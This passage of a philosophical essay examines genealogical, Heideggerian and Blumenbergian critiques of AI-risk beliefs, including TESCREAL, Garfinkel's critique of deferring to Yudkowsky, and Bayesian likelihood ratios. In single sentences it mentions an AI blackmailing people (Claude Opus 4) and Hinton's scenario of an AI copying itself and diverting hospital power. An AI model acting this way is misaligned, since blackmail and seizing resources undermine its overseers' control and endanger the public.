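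A vindicating genealogy raises confidence in the idea or value whose origin it explains. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined people who depend on one another for information about nearby dangers and opportunities. If they told the truth only when it suited them, they couldn't rely on one another, so the group does better if its members value truth for its own sake. Queloz points out that the effect of such a story depends on the audience, because someone who thinks that truth needs a divine source might take the same story as debunking.

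Foucault's own histories are usually called *problematizing*. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he describes how European states largely replaced public torture with prisons run to a timetable. Readers learn that a familiar arrangement once had alternatives, and may start to see it as a problem. Foucault isn't trying to show that some belief about prisons is false. Lorenzini (2020), in *On possibilising genealogy*, adds that a history of people who refused an arrangement can show readers how they might refuse it too.

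Srinivasan thinks Nietzsche and Foucault were asking what effects our ways of thinking have, including whose power they support. One of her examples is the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that talk of human rights became prominent in the 1970s and helped powerful states justify intervening abroad, while drawing attention away from inequality. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that a moral demand is not to blame for how people apply it. Srinivasan answers that Moyn is describing how talk of human rights functions. He could be right about that even if human rights are genuine.

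### Why debunking is difficult

Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named the genetic fallacy in 1934. In 1938, Hans Reichenbach distinguished the *context of discovery*, where a theory came from, from the *context of justification*, whether there is good reason to believe it. Reichenbach had lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and was writing in Istanbul, while the Nazis condemned theories, including his own, for their "Jewish origin". By his own standard, this history does not show that the distinction is correct.

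A debunker can avoid the fallacy by arguing that a belief is unjustified, without claiming that it is false. Srinivasan thinks the most promising version relies on the principle that people do not know something if the method they used could easily have led them to a false belief. But it is hard to say what the method was. Suppose a critic tells a feminist that she holds her views only because of her education, and that a different one would have given her the opposite views. She can reply that her method was to reflect on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory, not to believe what she was taught. The critic will object that she is assuming feminism is right, but the critic assumes it is wrong by describing her method as believing what she was taught.

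A sceptic about AI risk might say that people in Berkeley fear AI because their friends do. Those people might reply that an argument about what training selects for convinced them. Whether they formed their belief reliably depends partly on whether that argument is good, which the two sides already disagreed about.

Debunking arguments can also be turned against their own premises. Srinivasan notes that the principle about methods that could easily have led to error has a contingent history too, since philosophers who trained recently at Oxford are much more likely to accept it. She thinks a debunker can still make people notice that, if they regard a disputed belief of theirs as knowledge, they must think they were lucky in their background, much as people born after Darwin were luckier than William Paley, who mistook the results of evolution for design.

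### From eugenics to AGI

The best-known genealogy of rationalist ideas about AI is *The TESCREAL bundle*, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Gebru and Torres trace this race to seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings through technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

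*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, describes two waves of eugenics. In the first, reformers tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. In the second, enthusiasts hoped to make similar improvements with genetic engineering and other new technologies. The main link between them is Julian Huxley, a biologist who led the British Eugenics Society and popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. A modern transhumanist movement formed in the late 1980s. Several people who later shaped the debate about AI had ties to it, including Bostrom, who co-founded a transhumanist association in 1998, and Yudkowsky, who wrote on its mailing lists.

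Gebru and Torres conclude that the discriminatory attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks.

The abstract, part of which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, also contains an argument that doesn't depend on history, including Huxley's interest in eugenics. Engineers test a product against its intended use, but AGI has no defined use, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe. This is a reasonable worry, though testers can still look for particular dangers, such as whether a system would help someone make a weapon. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also opposes AGI as a goal. It begins from researchers'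 failure to agree on what AGI is, and disputes about their motives are only part of its case.

The origins of AGI research do not by themselves justify a judgement on it now, so the historical argument needs a warrant connecting the two. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered the statistics of correlation and regression, which critics of eugenics use without hesitation. Gebru relied on statistics when she and Joy Buolamwini showed in 2018 that commercial face-analysis systems misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

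A genealogical argument is better justified when it uses the past as evidence about the present. In Clearer Thinking's *The differences between analytic and continental philosophy* (2022), a podcast interview, the philosopher Alexander Prescott-Couch explains that if people once promoted an idea for bad reasons, or it once had bad effects, that is some reason to suspect the same today. This inference is legitimate, but Nietzsche warned that a practice's original purpose can differ greatly from its current one. The more time has passed, the more a genealogist needs to show that the old attitudes still have an effect.

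In 2023, Bostrom apologised for a racist email he sent to a transhumanist mailing list in the 1990s. His 2002 paper on existential risks also lists "dysgenic" pressures, the worry that less intelligent people will have more children, although he adds that human evolution is too slow for this to matter much. Eugenic ideas were therefore present near the beginning of the field, but they seem to play no part in the field's main argument, since none of Carlsmith's six premises ranks groups of people or mentions heredity.

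The concept of intelligence is a more promising link. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers on GPT-4, takes its definition of intelligence from a public statement on IQ research issued in 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*. The statement also discussed differences between racial groups, but the definition itself mentions only abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience. To complete the argument, a critic would have to show that borrowing the definition changed what the researchers built or how they tested it.

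### Replies to Gebru and Torres

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects to treating the seven movements as one ideology. Gebru and Torres put both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen in the bundle, but Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Brennan grants that they share assumptions, such as that AI will largely determine the future. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions that a medieval peasant would find striking, such as that citizens should elect their leaders, and they are still different parties. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

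Writers who disagree about AGI have made similar complaints. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind AGI, warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk making their target look more uniform than it is. In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, the futurist David Wood protests that the TESCREAL label lets critics attribute the worst qualities of anyone in the bundle to everyone else in it. Globaia's digest of Gebru and Torres's paper notes that not everyone linked to these movements holds all the views, and that many people in AI are unaware of the connection. The paper's claim is therefore about the ideas driving the race to build AGI. But if many of the people building it are unaware of the connection, Gebru and Torres need to explain how the ideas influence their work, perhaps through founders and funders.

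The dates also pose a problem for this genealogy, because John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed research towards human-level machine intelligence in 1955, two years before Huxley's essay and some three decades before the organised transhumanist movement. Gebru and Torres can plausibly answer that they are explaining the present race to build AGI, and that transhumanists helped revive the goal when most AI researchers avoided it. But AGI would still have several sources, including military funding and commercial competition, as Foucault would have expected. Calling the goal "rooted" in eugenics makes eugenics sound like the *Ursprung* that he told genealogists not to look for.

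Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is factual, because AI deserves more attention than climate change if it might kill everyone within 30 years, and not otherwise. Brennan is responding more to Torres's other writing on longtermism than to the history of eugenics, and understates the role of values. Two people who agree that the risk is 1 percent could still disagree about how much to sacrifice to reduce it, though finding out who first had the idea would not settle that disagreement either.

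Genealogists can also go wrong by neglecting the argument whose origins they trace. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) connects speculation about AI to science fiction, transhumanism and religious longing. He then argues against Bostrom that software given a fixed goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom would agree, since power is only a means in his instrumental convergence thesis.

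### Pasquinelli's history of labour

In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli uses history to explain AI and is much less concerned with what its makers believe. He argues that the designers of computing machines imitated the way managers had already divided human work.

One of his main examples is Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculators in nineteenth-century England. In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had organised the calculation of enormous mathematical tables like factory work. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a small group broke them down into simple steps, and dozens of workers with little mathematical training did the adding and subtracting.

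This was possible because of the method of differences. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7 apart, and those gaps grow by 2. The next gap is therefore 9 and the next square is 25, which a worker can calculate without knowing how to multiply. Babbage saw that a machine could do this too, and designed his Difference Engine to replace the workers at the bottom.

Pasquinelli finds the same pattern in the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. He argues that it automated the labour of recognising patterns, using statistical methods from psychologists who measured mental abilities.

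The charge of genetic fallacy does not apply, because Pasquinelli does not infer from a belief's origin that it is false. He claims that people had divided up the work before anyone built the machine, which other historians can check. This was true in Babbage's case. Neural networks are harder for him to explain this way, since their inventors also drew on models of nerve cells, and he has to argue that the biology mattered less than people suppose.

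If AI systems copy the skills of large numbers of workers, it is natural to ask who owns the copy and who profits from it. We can infer much less from this history about how capable or dangerous the systems might become. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games, and beat one of the strongest chess programs in the world.

### Yudkowsky's concession

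Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, argues that the causes of a belief can be relevant to whether we should accept it, a more moderate view than that of people who cite the fallacy to dismiss every question about origins. For example, we trust a move by the chess computer Deep Blue because we know what kind of program chose it. But chemists are right to accept the ring structure of benzene, even though the chemist August Kekulé is said to have first seen it in a dream. Yudkowsky explains that the original cause of a belief is different from all the evidence now known for and against it. The experiments on benzene are so conclusive that chemists would be right to accept the structure even if the idea had come from a fraudulent medium.

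When the evidence is less clear-cut, he says, people do need to consider where ideas came from. They should give more credence to experts whose field has earned respect, and distrust people with dubious motives who cannot offer arguments independent of their authority. Following a suggestion by Hal Finney, a programmer who commented on the post, he calls this legitimate use of origins the *genetic heuristic*. He also advises readers to be wary of using it against beliefs they dislike, and to give technical arguments priority wherever they exist.

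The evidence for extinction by superintelligence is far less conclusive than the evidence for benzene's structure, so the origin of the belief matters by Yudkowsky's own rule. He could answer that readers should begin with the technical arguments, which is good advice. But some readers will study those arguments carefully and still be unable to say whether the risk is nearer 5 percent or 95 percent. They have good reason to look at who produced the arguments and how.

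Even honest people can produce a biased set of arguments. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines scientists at a drug company who prove that a drug lacks one feared side effect but miss another because they put all their effort into the first. Similarly, people who have spent 20 years looking for ways AI could kill everyone have probably found more of those than reasons it would not.

### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

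In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, applied this kind of reasoning to Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). He was responding to Yudkowsky's recent writing, which treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. Garfinkel worried that readers were adopting this view out of respect for Yudkowsky, and gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence.

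Garfinkel's clearest examples are old. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected dangerous nanotechnology no later than 2010, and thought it would probably lead to extinction unless superintelligence came first. In 2001, he guessed that his small team would build an AI more capable than humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that could improve itself and needed little computing power. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel's other examples are more disputable, because they depend on whether particular arguments for AI risk were as weak as he believes.

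Garfinkel concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than to other smart people who have thought about it for a long time. He did not conclude that AI is safe, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent. He admitted that he had cherry-picked his examples.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that many people have cleaner records only because they never made a bold claim. Garfinkel answered that unusually original people aren't necessarily unusually good at estimating probabilities. He is right, and his post was about probabilities. But a list of mistakes cannot show how often someone is right, which would require a full record of dated predictions. Garfinkel later agreed that he hadn't adequately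 supported his conclusion about deference.

The post resembles Xenophanes' remark that horses, if they could draw, would draw their gods as horses. If Yudkowsky would predict imminent doom whether or not it was coming, his prediction is little evidence that it is.

### Likelihood ratios

Probability theory makes this reasoning exact. Suppose you give a claim a 20 percent chance of being true before you learn what some community thinks of it. You also estimate that the community would believe such a claim 90 percent of the time if it were true and 30 percent if it were false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 200 would be true, and the community would believe 180 of those. It would also believe 240 of the 800 false ones. Of the 420 claims it would believe, 180, or 43 percent, would be true. Learning that the community believes the claim should therefore raise your credence from 20 to 43 percent.

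The *likelihood ratio* here is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3. Multiplying your starting odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives 3 to 4, which is the same 43 percent. In numerical terms, alethic indifference is a ratio of 1: if the community would believe the claim 90 percent of the time whether or not it was true, your credence stays at 20 percent.

A reader who had trusted the community and then accepted a complete debunking would therefore go from 43 percent back to 20, not to zero. To push the figure lower, a genealogist would have to show that the community is more likely to believe such claims when they are false than when they are true, and a disreputable origin is not enough to show that. Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.3, for example, would give about 8 percent.

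The same calculation supports what Yudkowsky says about benzene. If experiments favour a claim by 1,000 to 1, your credence rises from 20 percent to 99.6 percent without the community's opinion and 99.9 percent with it, so the opinion hardly matters. If the evidence favours the claim by only 2 to 1, your credence rises to 33 percent without the opinion and 60 percent with it.

These figures are correct only if the community's opinion is independent of the other evidence, and often it isn't. If its members believe in AI risk because of the same arguments you have just assessed, adding their opinion counts those arguments twice. Members who learned to reason from the Sequences are also not independent of one another, so the agreement of a thousand of them is much weaker evidence than the agreement of a thousand independent witnesses.

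Numbers like 0.9 and 0.3 are also hard to estimate. Garfinkel's list bears on the 0.3, because each false alarm is evidence that Yudkowsky raises alarms when there is no danger. Evidence about the 0.9 could come only from alarms that proved justified. The ratio also depends on how you describe the method, which is the problem Srinivasan raises. You will probably put it close to 1 if you think of rationalists as people who grew up on science fiction about killer robots, and higher if you think of them as people who took Covid seriously in February 2020.

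### Concepts and power

You can use a likelihood ratio to update your credence in a claim, but only as the claim is already worded. Genealogists often want to examine that wording. Grba points out that when Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002, he included a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as well as extinction. A peaceful and sustainable world that stopped developing new technology could therefore count as an existential catastrophe, alongside a nuclear holocaust. Someone who puts existential risk at 10 percent may not have noticed that they accepted this definition, and evidence about the community's reliability would not reveal it.

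The calculation also leaves out what people do with a belief. Gebru and Torres say that companies use talk of safety to avoid accountability. That could be true whether the chance of catastrophe is 43 percent or zero, because companies can exploit a real danger as well as an imaginary one. The claim is about the present, so anyone who doubts it can ask which companies have done this and what they avoided. Lobbying records might answer that, though the history of eugenics cannot. If the records supported the claim, a government would have good reason to distrust the companies' advice on safety, but it would still have to find out how large the danger was.

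## Interpretive and historical diagnosis of technology

Continental critics often study the history of technology to interpret the present. Heidegger's essay on enframing contains an argument with different kinds of steps, though many readers remember the essay as a lament about machines.

### Heidegger's essay as an argument

| Step in the essay | Kind of step |
|---|---|
| Technology is a means to an end and a human activity | Definition that Heidegger accepts |
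| A correct definition can miss what is essential | Premise |
| A means is a kind of cause, and for the Greeks a cause helped to bring a thing into view, so technology is a way of revealing things | Inference, based on the history of words |
| The windmill and the coalfield, the old bridge and the power station on the Rhine | Examples |
| Modern technology reveals things as stock, ready for use | Redescription |
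| People take part in this way of seeing but do not control it | Inference |
| It is the supreme danger | Inference and value judgement |

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger accepts as correct the ordinary definition of technology as a means to an end, which fits a radar station as well as a weather vane. But he argues that the definition is not "true", because it picks out something relevant and leaves out what matters most, as when someone calls a wedding ring a small band of metal. He also thinks the definition misleads people in practice. If technology is only a means, every problem with it looks like a failure of control that more control would fix.

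Heidegger then asks what a means is. A means brings something about, so it is a cause, and philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished four kinds of cause. A silver chalice, for example, depends on the silver, the shape of a chalice, the rite it is for, and the silversmith. Heidegger argues that the Greek word for cause, *aition*, meant what something is indebted to, and that the four causes together let the chalice appear. He concludes that making things is a way of revealing them, and that technology is too.

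The weakest inference in the essay is from the meanings of Greek words to a conclusion about technology today. If Heidegger is right about the words, he has shown how some Greeks thought about making things. He also needs to assume that the old words preserve an insight that later ones lost. He overstates his case about the words, too. He denies that Aristotle had any notion of a cause that simply produces an effect, but Aristotle's examples in the *Physics* include a father as the cause of his child.

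Readers can set aside the Greek terms and keep a modest version of the conclusion, that tools affect how the world looks to the people who use them. For example, a surveyor with a map of ore deposits will see a mountain differently from a shepherd. The rest of the essay's argument depends on little more than this claim.

Heidegger uses examples to contrast older and modern technology. A windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, while a mine supplies coal that is stored until somebody needs it. An old wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine for centuries, but a power station uses the river to drive turbines that feed a network of cables. Heidegger says the river has become part of the power station, reversing the usual description of a power station built into a river. He answers the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape by saying that it is one only as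 a sight for tour groups sent there by the holiday industry. He calls things seen as supplies kept ready for use *standing-reserve*. An airliner on a runway is standing-reserve because every part of it must be ready for takeoff.

Heidegger's examples succeed if readers recognise something they had half noticed, though they don't prove that everything in the modern world appears this way. One way to check that recognition is to try the description on older cases. Medieval millers also dammed streams and kept the water in ponds until they wanted to grind, so storing energy can't be what distinguishes modern technology. A better candidate is the chain Heidegger describes, in which coal makes steam, steam drives a factory, and each stage exists to supply the next, always for "the maximum yield at the minimum expense". The miller's water ground the village's grain, and the process ended there.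 The difference is then one of scale and connection, which historians can trace, and it probably grew gradually.

Heidegger's next example is a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather, but the timber industry now directs his work, whether he knows it or not. The industry needs cellulose to make paper for the newspapers and magazines that shape public opinion. Heidegger infers that people do not control this way of seeing things as resources, which he calls enframing, although it could not exist without them. He denies that enframing is an unalterable fate, because people who recognise it already have a freer relation to it.

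People plausibly do not choose the background against which things make sense to them, just as they do not choose their first language. But that background could still be produced entirely by people and their institutions. Heidegger sometimes writes as if something else produces it, for example when he says that enframing "challenges" people to treat nature as a resource.

Heidegger warns that people may come to see one another as stock, as in talk of "human resources" or a clinic's "supply of patients", while believing themselves masters of the earth. He also warns that enframing drives out other ways of seeing and hides the fact that it is only one of them. He therefore writes that the threat "does not come in the first instance from the potentially lethal machines".

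A rationalist will object that extinction would be worse than enframing. The objection is strong even on Heidegger's terms, because if everyone were dead, nothing could be revealed to anyone. He could reply that he is describing harm that has already begun, without comparing it to other harms. But he calls enframing "the supreme danger" and gives no argument for ranking it above extinction.

He also proposes no policy. He quotes the poet Hölderlin's line that a saving power grows where the danger is, and suggests that art might help people see things differently. The Greeks used the same word, *techne*, for art and craft.

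### A current defence

Iain Thomson's *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (February 2025) applies this approach to gene editing and chatbots. Thomson interprets technology as a historical way of disclosing the world, which shapes what makes sense to people in a given period. He therefore asks what the present alarm about AI discloses, as well as whether it is justified.

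Thomson relies on Heidegger's distinction between fear and anxiety. Fear has an object, such as an approaching bear, whereas anxiety has none and shows that people no longer feel at home in a world that used to seem familiar. Thomson also recalls that Heidegger told his students in 1951 that the most worrying thing about a worrying time was that "we are still not thinking". A sense of emergency makes people rush to regain control before they have asked how technology is changing them.

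This helps explain why a Heideggerian may seem to evade the question of whether governments should halt AI development. But much of the alarm about AI has a definite object. Thomson himself describes a scenario, suggested by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in which an AI copies itself and diverts electricity from hospitals and water plants. A critic has to show that such dangers are not real before treating this alarm as anxiety.

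Thomson writes that the only empirical basis he can find for apocalyptic worries is that models sometimes acquire abilities their programmers did not plan, such as writing computer code. He also argues that people who expect superintelligence wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity that grows with the size of a system. Both are ordinary factual claims about AI that new evidence could make outdated. His book appeared before Anthropic reported the blackmail by Claude Opus 4 that Yudkowsky and Soares cite.

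### Hui from the apocalypse to prosthesis

Hui also thinks that fear of AI shows a misunderstanding of technology. His 2023 essay on ChatGPT begins with a general expectation that the end is near. People already feared climate collapse, and now they also fear AI, because a machine seems to have mastered language, which philosophers long regarded as distinctively human. Hui argues that expecting an apocalypse prevents people from seeing what is new about the machine. He notes that trains, cars and aeroplanes frightened people too, but few now worry that these will escape human control.

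Hui thinks AI still frightens people because they picture it as an old kind of machine. He criticizes Searle's Chinese Room for relying on the same picture, and he supports the criticism with a history. In 1790, Kant gave philosophy a new model in the living organism, which maintains itself in a way that clockwork cannot. Hui concludes that, since cybernetics, the contrast between machine and organism no longer shows what machines can do.

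The next step, from Simondon, is that artisans with simple tools stood at the centre of the work because their bodies and intelligence supplied what the tools lacked. An information machine organises much of the work itself, so people who still imagine themselves at the centre experience it as a rival. According to Hui, people had welcomed the relief when animals took over heavy labour, and again when steam engines replaced the animals.

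That history is too simple. In 1826, weavers in Lancashire smashed power looms, many of them driven by steam. They knew what the looms were, and they were losing their livelihoods. Their example suggests that people can fear replacement because they need wages, without misunderstanding themselves or machines.

Hui uses the phrase "discourse of replacement" for the way both frightened workers and the technology industry talk about machines taking jobs. Workers ask which jobs are safe, while companies keep announcing the end of various occupations. Universities train students to build the systems that replace workers. Hui calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy and compares it to the reasoning of an alcoholic who treats each drink as an excuse for the next. He adds that nobody has turned the talk of replacement into a plan for freeing people from drudgery. Meanwhile, critics overlook the poorly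 paid workers, often in developing countries, who check the machines' answers.

Hui makes a good interpretive point when he calls talk of machines replacing workers a self-fulfilling prophecy. A company can sell the same program as a substitute for translators or as a tool for them, and the choice is not purely technical. But the prophecy is self-fulfilling only if the talk helps cause the replacement. A simpler explanation is that employers replace workers when doing so is cheaper, whatever anyone says about it. Hui could answer this by finding companies with similar costs that made different choices because they thought about the machines differently, but his essay has no such cases.

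Hui closes with three proposals. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had published a letter, signed by nearly 35,000 people, calling on AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hui first proposes suspending human-like stereotypes of machines instead, and designing technology as a prosthesis that helps its users realise their potential. Second, he wants people to understand how machines work and fit them to different ways of life, to preserve a diversity of species, thought and technology. Third, he asks people to give up the idea that history is heading towards an apocalypse, so that they can experiment with ethical ways of living with machines.

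These proposals might improve technology, but they answer the letter only if the danger comes mainly from misunderstanding. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be alien and to adapt its plans as it learns, so they do not rely on either of the pictures Hui criticises. Hui's history of recursion may support their worry, because a recursive machine that can cope with failure would be harder to stop if it had the wrong aim. Hui calls the singularity a misleading myth, but that claim is partly a forecast, and his history does not establish it.

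### *Kant Machine* and Lee's objection

In *Kant Machine* (2026), Hui asks what AI can know and judge. In an interview summarised in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026), he doubts that larger datasets will automatically make machines more knowing. He cites Jorge Luis Borges's story about Funes, who cannot generalise because he forgets nothing. The comparison does not fit neural networks that do generalise, such as the one in Belrose and Pope's addition example.

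Hui also thinks that alignment, the effort to make AI follow human norms, starts from the wrong question. Norms differ between and within countries, and a machine that follows rules imposed by someone else by definition lacks moral autonomy, which Kant understood as giving oneself laws through reason. Hui concludes that people should not hand over judgements such as the choice of military targets to machines. This is a good argument against treating a machine as a moral judge, but it does not make alignment pointless, because people still need things without moral autonomy, such as locks, to work.

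In *The Thinking Machine*, a response in *e-flux* to Hui's book, Lee (2026) accepts that automata, cybernetics and AI are historically connected but disputes Hui's account of how. On Lee's reading, Hui describes a single development in which machines first carry out steps, then use feedback, then learn and then reflect, which opens the way to technical autonomy. Recursivity is supposed to connect these stages, but Lee replies that the term covers quite different operations. Some mathematical functions are defined in terms of themselves, a training program repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce error, and a chatbot predicts each word from the words before it. All three return to an earlier result, but for different reasons and with different effects.

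Lee supports this with a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed that networks of simplified on-off neurons can carry out logical operations. In a network with loops, activity can keep circulating and influence what happens much later, so the network behaves as if it remembers. But McCulloch and Pitts did not claim to explain how memory arises in a brain. Lee thinks Hui should have been equally careful about moving from recursion to reflection.

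Lee also points out that a deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. A conversation affects the model's next answer without retraining it, though the company may later use the feedback in another round of training. Anyone who describes the model as continuously transforming itself therefore credits it with work done by the company's staff. The same problem affects the 2023 essay, where Hui describes learning machines that improve by interpreting noise and failure.

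The final objection draws on Kant, who wrote that a wound-up turnspit moves by itself only in the sense that it runs a mechanism someone placed inside it. Similarly, a program that checks its conduct against a fixed standard has not given itself that standard, no matter how often it checks.

Lee argues that Hui conflates things that his sources distinguish, and gives page numbers so that readers can check. Lee does not ask Hui for a prediction or a probability. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, since Hui says in the interview that machines cannot achieve moral autonomy.

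Lee raises an objection that an engineer might make to Hui's "peace machine", in which peace is a process that people must keep revising. Lee likes the idea but notes that Hui specifies no states, no rule for moving between them and no test of whether the process is converging. Lee's own conclusion is open to the same objection. Lee asks whether a machine can "produce difference" and change "the conditions of its own becoming", but doesn't say what would show that one had.

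### Löwith, Blumenberg and the end of the world

Hui introduces the apocalypse through a dispute between two German philosophers. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith, a former student of Heidegger, argued that the modern belief in progress is a secular version of Christian eschatology, the doctrine of the last things. The Greeks generally saw history as a cycle of growth and decay, while Jews and Christians saw it as a single story with a final fulfilment. Löwith held that Condorcet, Hegel and Marx kept the structure of that story but removed God from it. In *Secularization, a valid category?*, Torbidoni (2020) summarizes Löwith's thesis as the claim that modern historical consciousness moves an essentially otherworldly history of salvation into this world. Löwith therefore considered belief in progress a confused mixture of faith and reason.

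In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, first published in German in 1966, Blumenberg (1983) disputes any explanation of one thing as the secularized form of another, such as calling university examinations a secularized Last Judgment. Writers can find examples that fit this formula almost anywhere. Blumenberg does not object to calling a society more secular because the church has less influence.

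Blumenberg takes his tests from the legal meaning of secularization, the seizure of church property, as when German princes divided up bishoprics in 1803. Someone who alleges a seizure has to identify the property and show that it rightfully belonged to the church and that the new owner took it unilaterally. Blumenberg puts the same burden of proof on anyone who says that a modern idea really belongs to Christianity.

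Löwith thought Blumenberg demanded too much. Hans-Georg Gadamer, a philosopher of interpretation, replied that the concept of secularization reveals a hidden dimension of meaning in the present. Blumenberg asked how that meaning came to be hidden and how anyone could tell it was there. His demand to identify what passed from one set of beliefs to the other is reasonable, even though his comparison to property is flawed because people can borrow an idea without depriving its first owners of it.

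Blumenberg thinks that Löwith's account of progress fails this demand. In eschatology, an event breaks into history from outside, whereas believers in progress extend into the future a process they can already observe. By the time the idea of progress arose, Christians also felt more terror than hope about the last things. Blumenberg traces the idea to other sources. Astronomers had found that observations over long periods made their results more accurate, and seventeenth-century scientists justified their break with Aristotle by pointing to what they had since discovered. Meanwhile, writers were disputing whether ancient literature was a permanent model.

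The thesis that AI doom is a religious story has the same form as Löwith's. Hui opens by citing Blumenberg's warning against such explanations, but he then says that technological optimists and cultural pessimists both project an apocalyptic end. Thomson links fears of AI doom to a culture shaped by Christian visions of the end, and calls OpenAI's mission of creating a superintelligence to solve humanity's problems a "barely displaced theological urge".

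Christian eschatology and AI doom both involve an overwhelming power and an end that may come soon. Eschatology also inspired terror, which made it an unlikely source for belief in progress but fits AI doom very well. But the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict brings no judgement, and nobody is saved. It would result from engineering already under way, so their forecast extends a process within history, as belief in progress does. They also want governments to prevent it, whereas Christians don't expect to prevent the Last Judgment.

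The fear also probably did not originate in Christianity. Thomson traces the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted tools get out of control, to about 150 AD and Lucian, a pagan satirist who made fun of Christians. Some later sources also owe little to scripture. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines and predicted that they would come to dominate people. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would cause an "intelligence explosion".

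The case for a religious origin is stronger for the hope of an AI paradise than for the fear of AI doom. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, wrote the introduction to the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*, by the Jesuit theologian Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who expected evolution to culminate in Christ. Extending the case to AI doom would require similar evidence about the people who developed that argument. Even then, a religious origin would not show that they were wrong.

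Blumenberg's alternative to secularization is *reoccupation*. Christianity had taught people to expect an account of history as a whole, and they still expected one after they gave up the Christian account. Modern thinkers met this expectation by stretching a new and modest idea, that knowledge can improve over time, into a law of inevitable progress.

This probably describes some writing about AI better than the charge that it is disguised religion. Carlsmith's first five premises concern incentives, engineering and the loss of human control. Only the sixth, that this loss would be an existential catastrophe, requires a view of the human story as a whole. A reader who thinks nobody can settle the sixth premise could still accept the first five and worry about losing control.

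### How a diagnosis fails

One reader can defeat another's diagnosis by offering a better reading of the same examples. Heidegger says that profit-making in the timber industry commands the forester, and a Marxist might conclude that capitalism explains the case without enframing, because competing firms have to treat forests as stock or lose money. A defender of Heidegger could answer that Soviet engineers dammed the Dnieper for electricity, although no private owner stood to profit. The Marxist might then point to military competition with capitalist states. Defenders of each reading have to explain cases that seem to favour the other, so the choice between them is more than a matter of taste.

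A diagnosis can also rest on bad history. Heidegger uses a silver chalice to illustrate an older and less demanding relation to things. But Athens got much of its silver from the mines at Laurion, where thousands of enslaved people dug the ore, and Aristotle called a slave a living tool. Greeks could evidently see the earth as a store of metal and people as equipment. Heidegger might reply that this attitude was not yet dominant, which is probably true, but he would then be making a claim about how common the attitude was, which cannot be established from a single chalice.

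Heidegger is reluctant to accept dates as evidence against his account. He concedes that modern physics began in the seventeenth century, well before machine power, which seems to show that enframing came too late to have shaped it. He answers that modern technology is "historically earlier" because physicists already treated nature as a calculable system of forces. A historian can check the more modest claim that this attitude came before the machines. Descartes, for example, hoped in 1637 to make people masters and possessors of nature. But if enframing counts as earlier whatever the documents show, the claim is no longer historical in the usual sense.

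The hardest failure to notice is relying on a scheme that fits every case. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) finds enframing in the mathematics of language models. These models use a formula called softmax to turn scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so two options with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of about 73 and 27 percent. Shakeri compares this to the conformity that Heidegger called *das Man*, in which people measure everything by a common public standard.

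A setting called temperature changes how strongly the formula favours the higher score. Raising it from 1 to 10 brings the weights to about 52 and 48 percent, which Shakeri interprets as the levelling of all differences. Lowering it to 0.1 gives the first option more than 99.9 percent, which Shakeri compares to idle talk, another of Heidegger's terms for conformity. The diagnosis therefore applies at both high and low temperatures. It also applies to models that represent their own uncertainty and to methods designed to make models fairer, because Shakeri regards these as improvements in calculation that leave calculation itself unquestioned.

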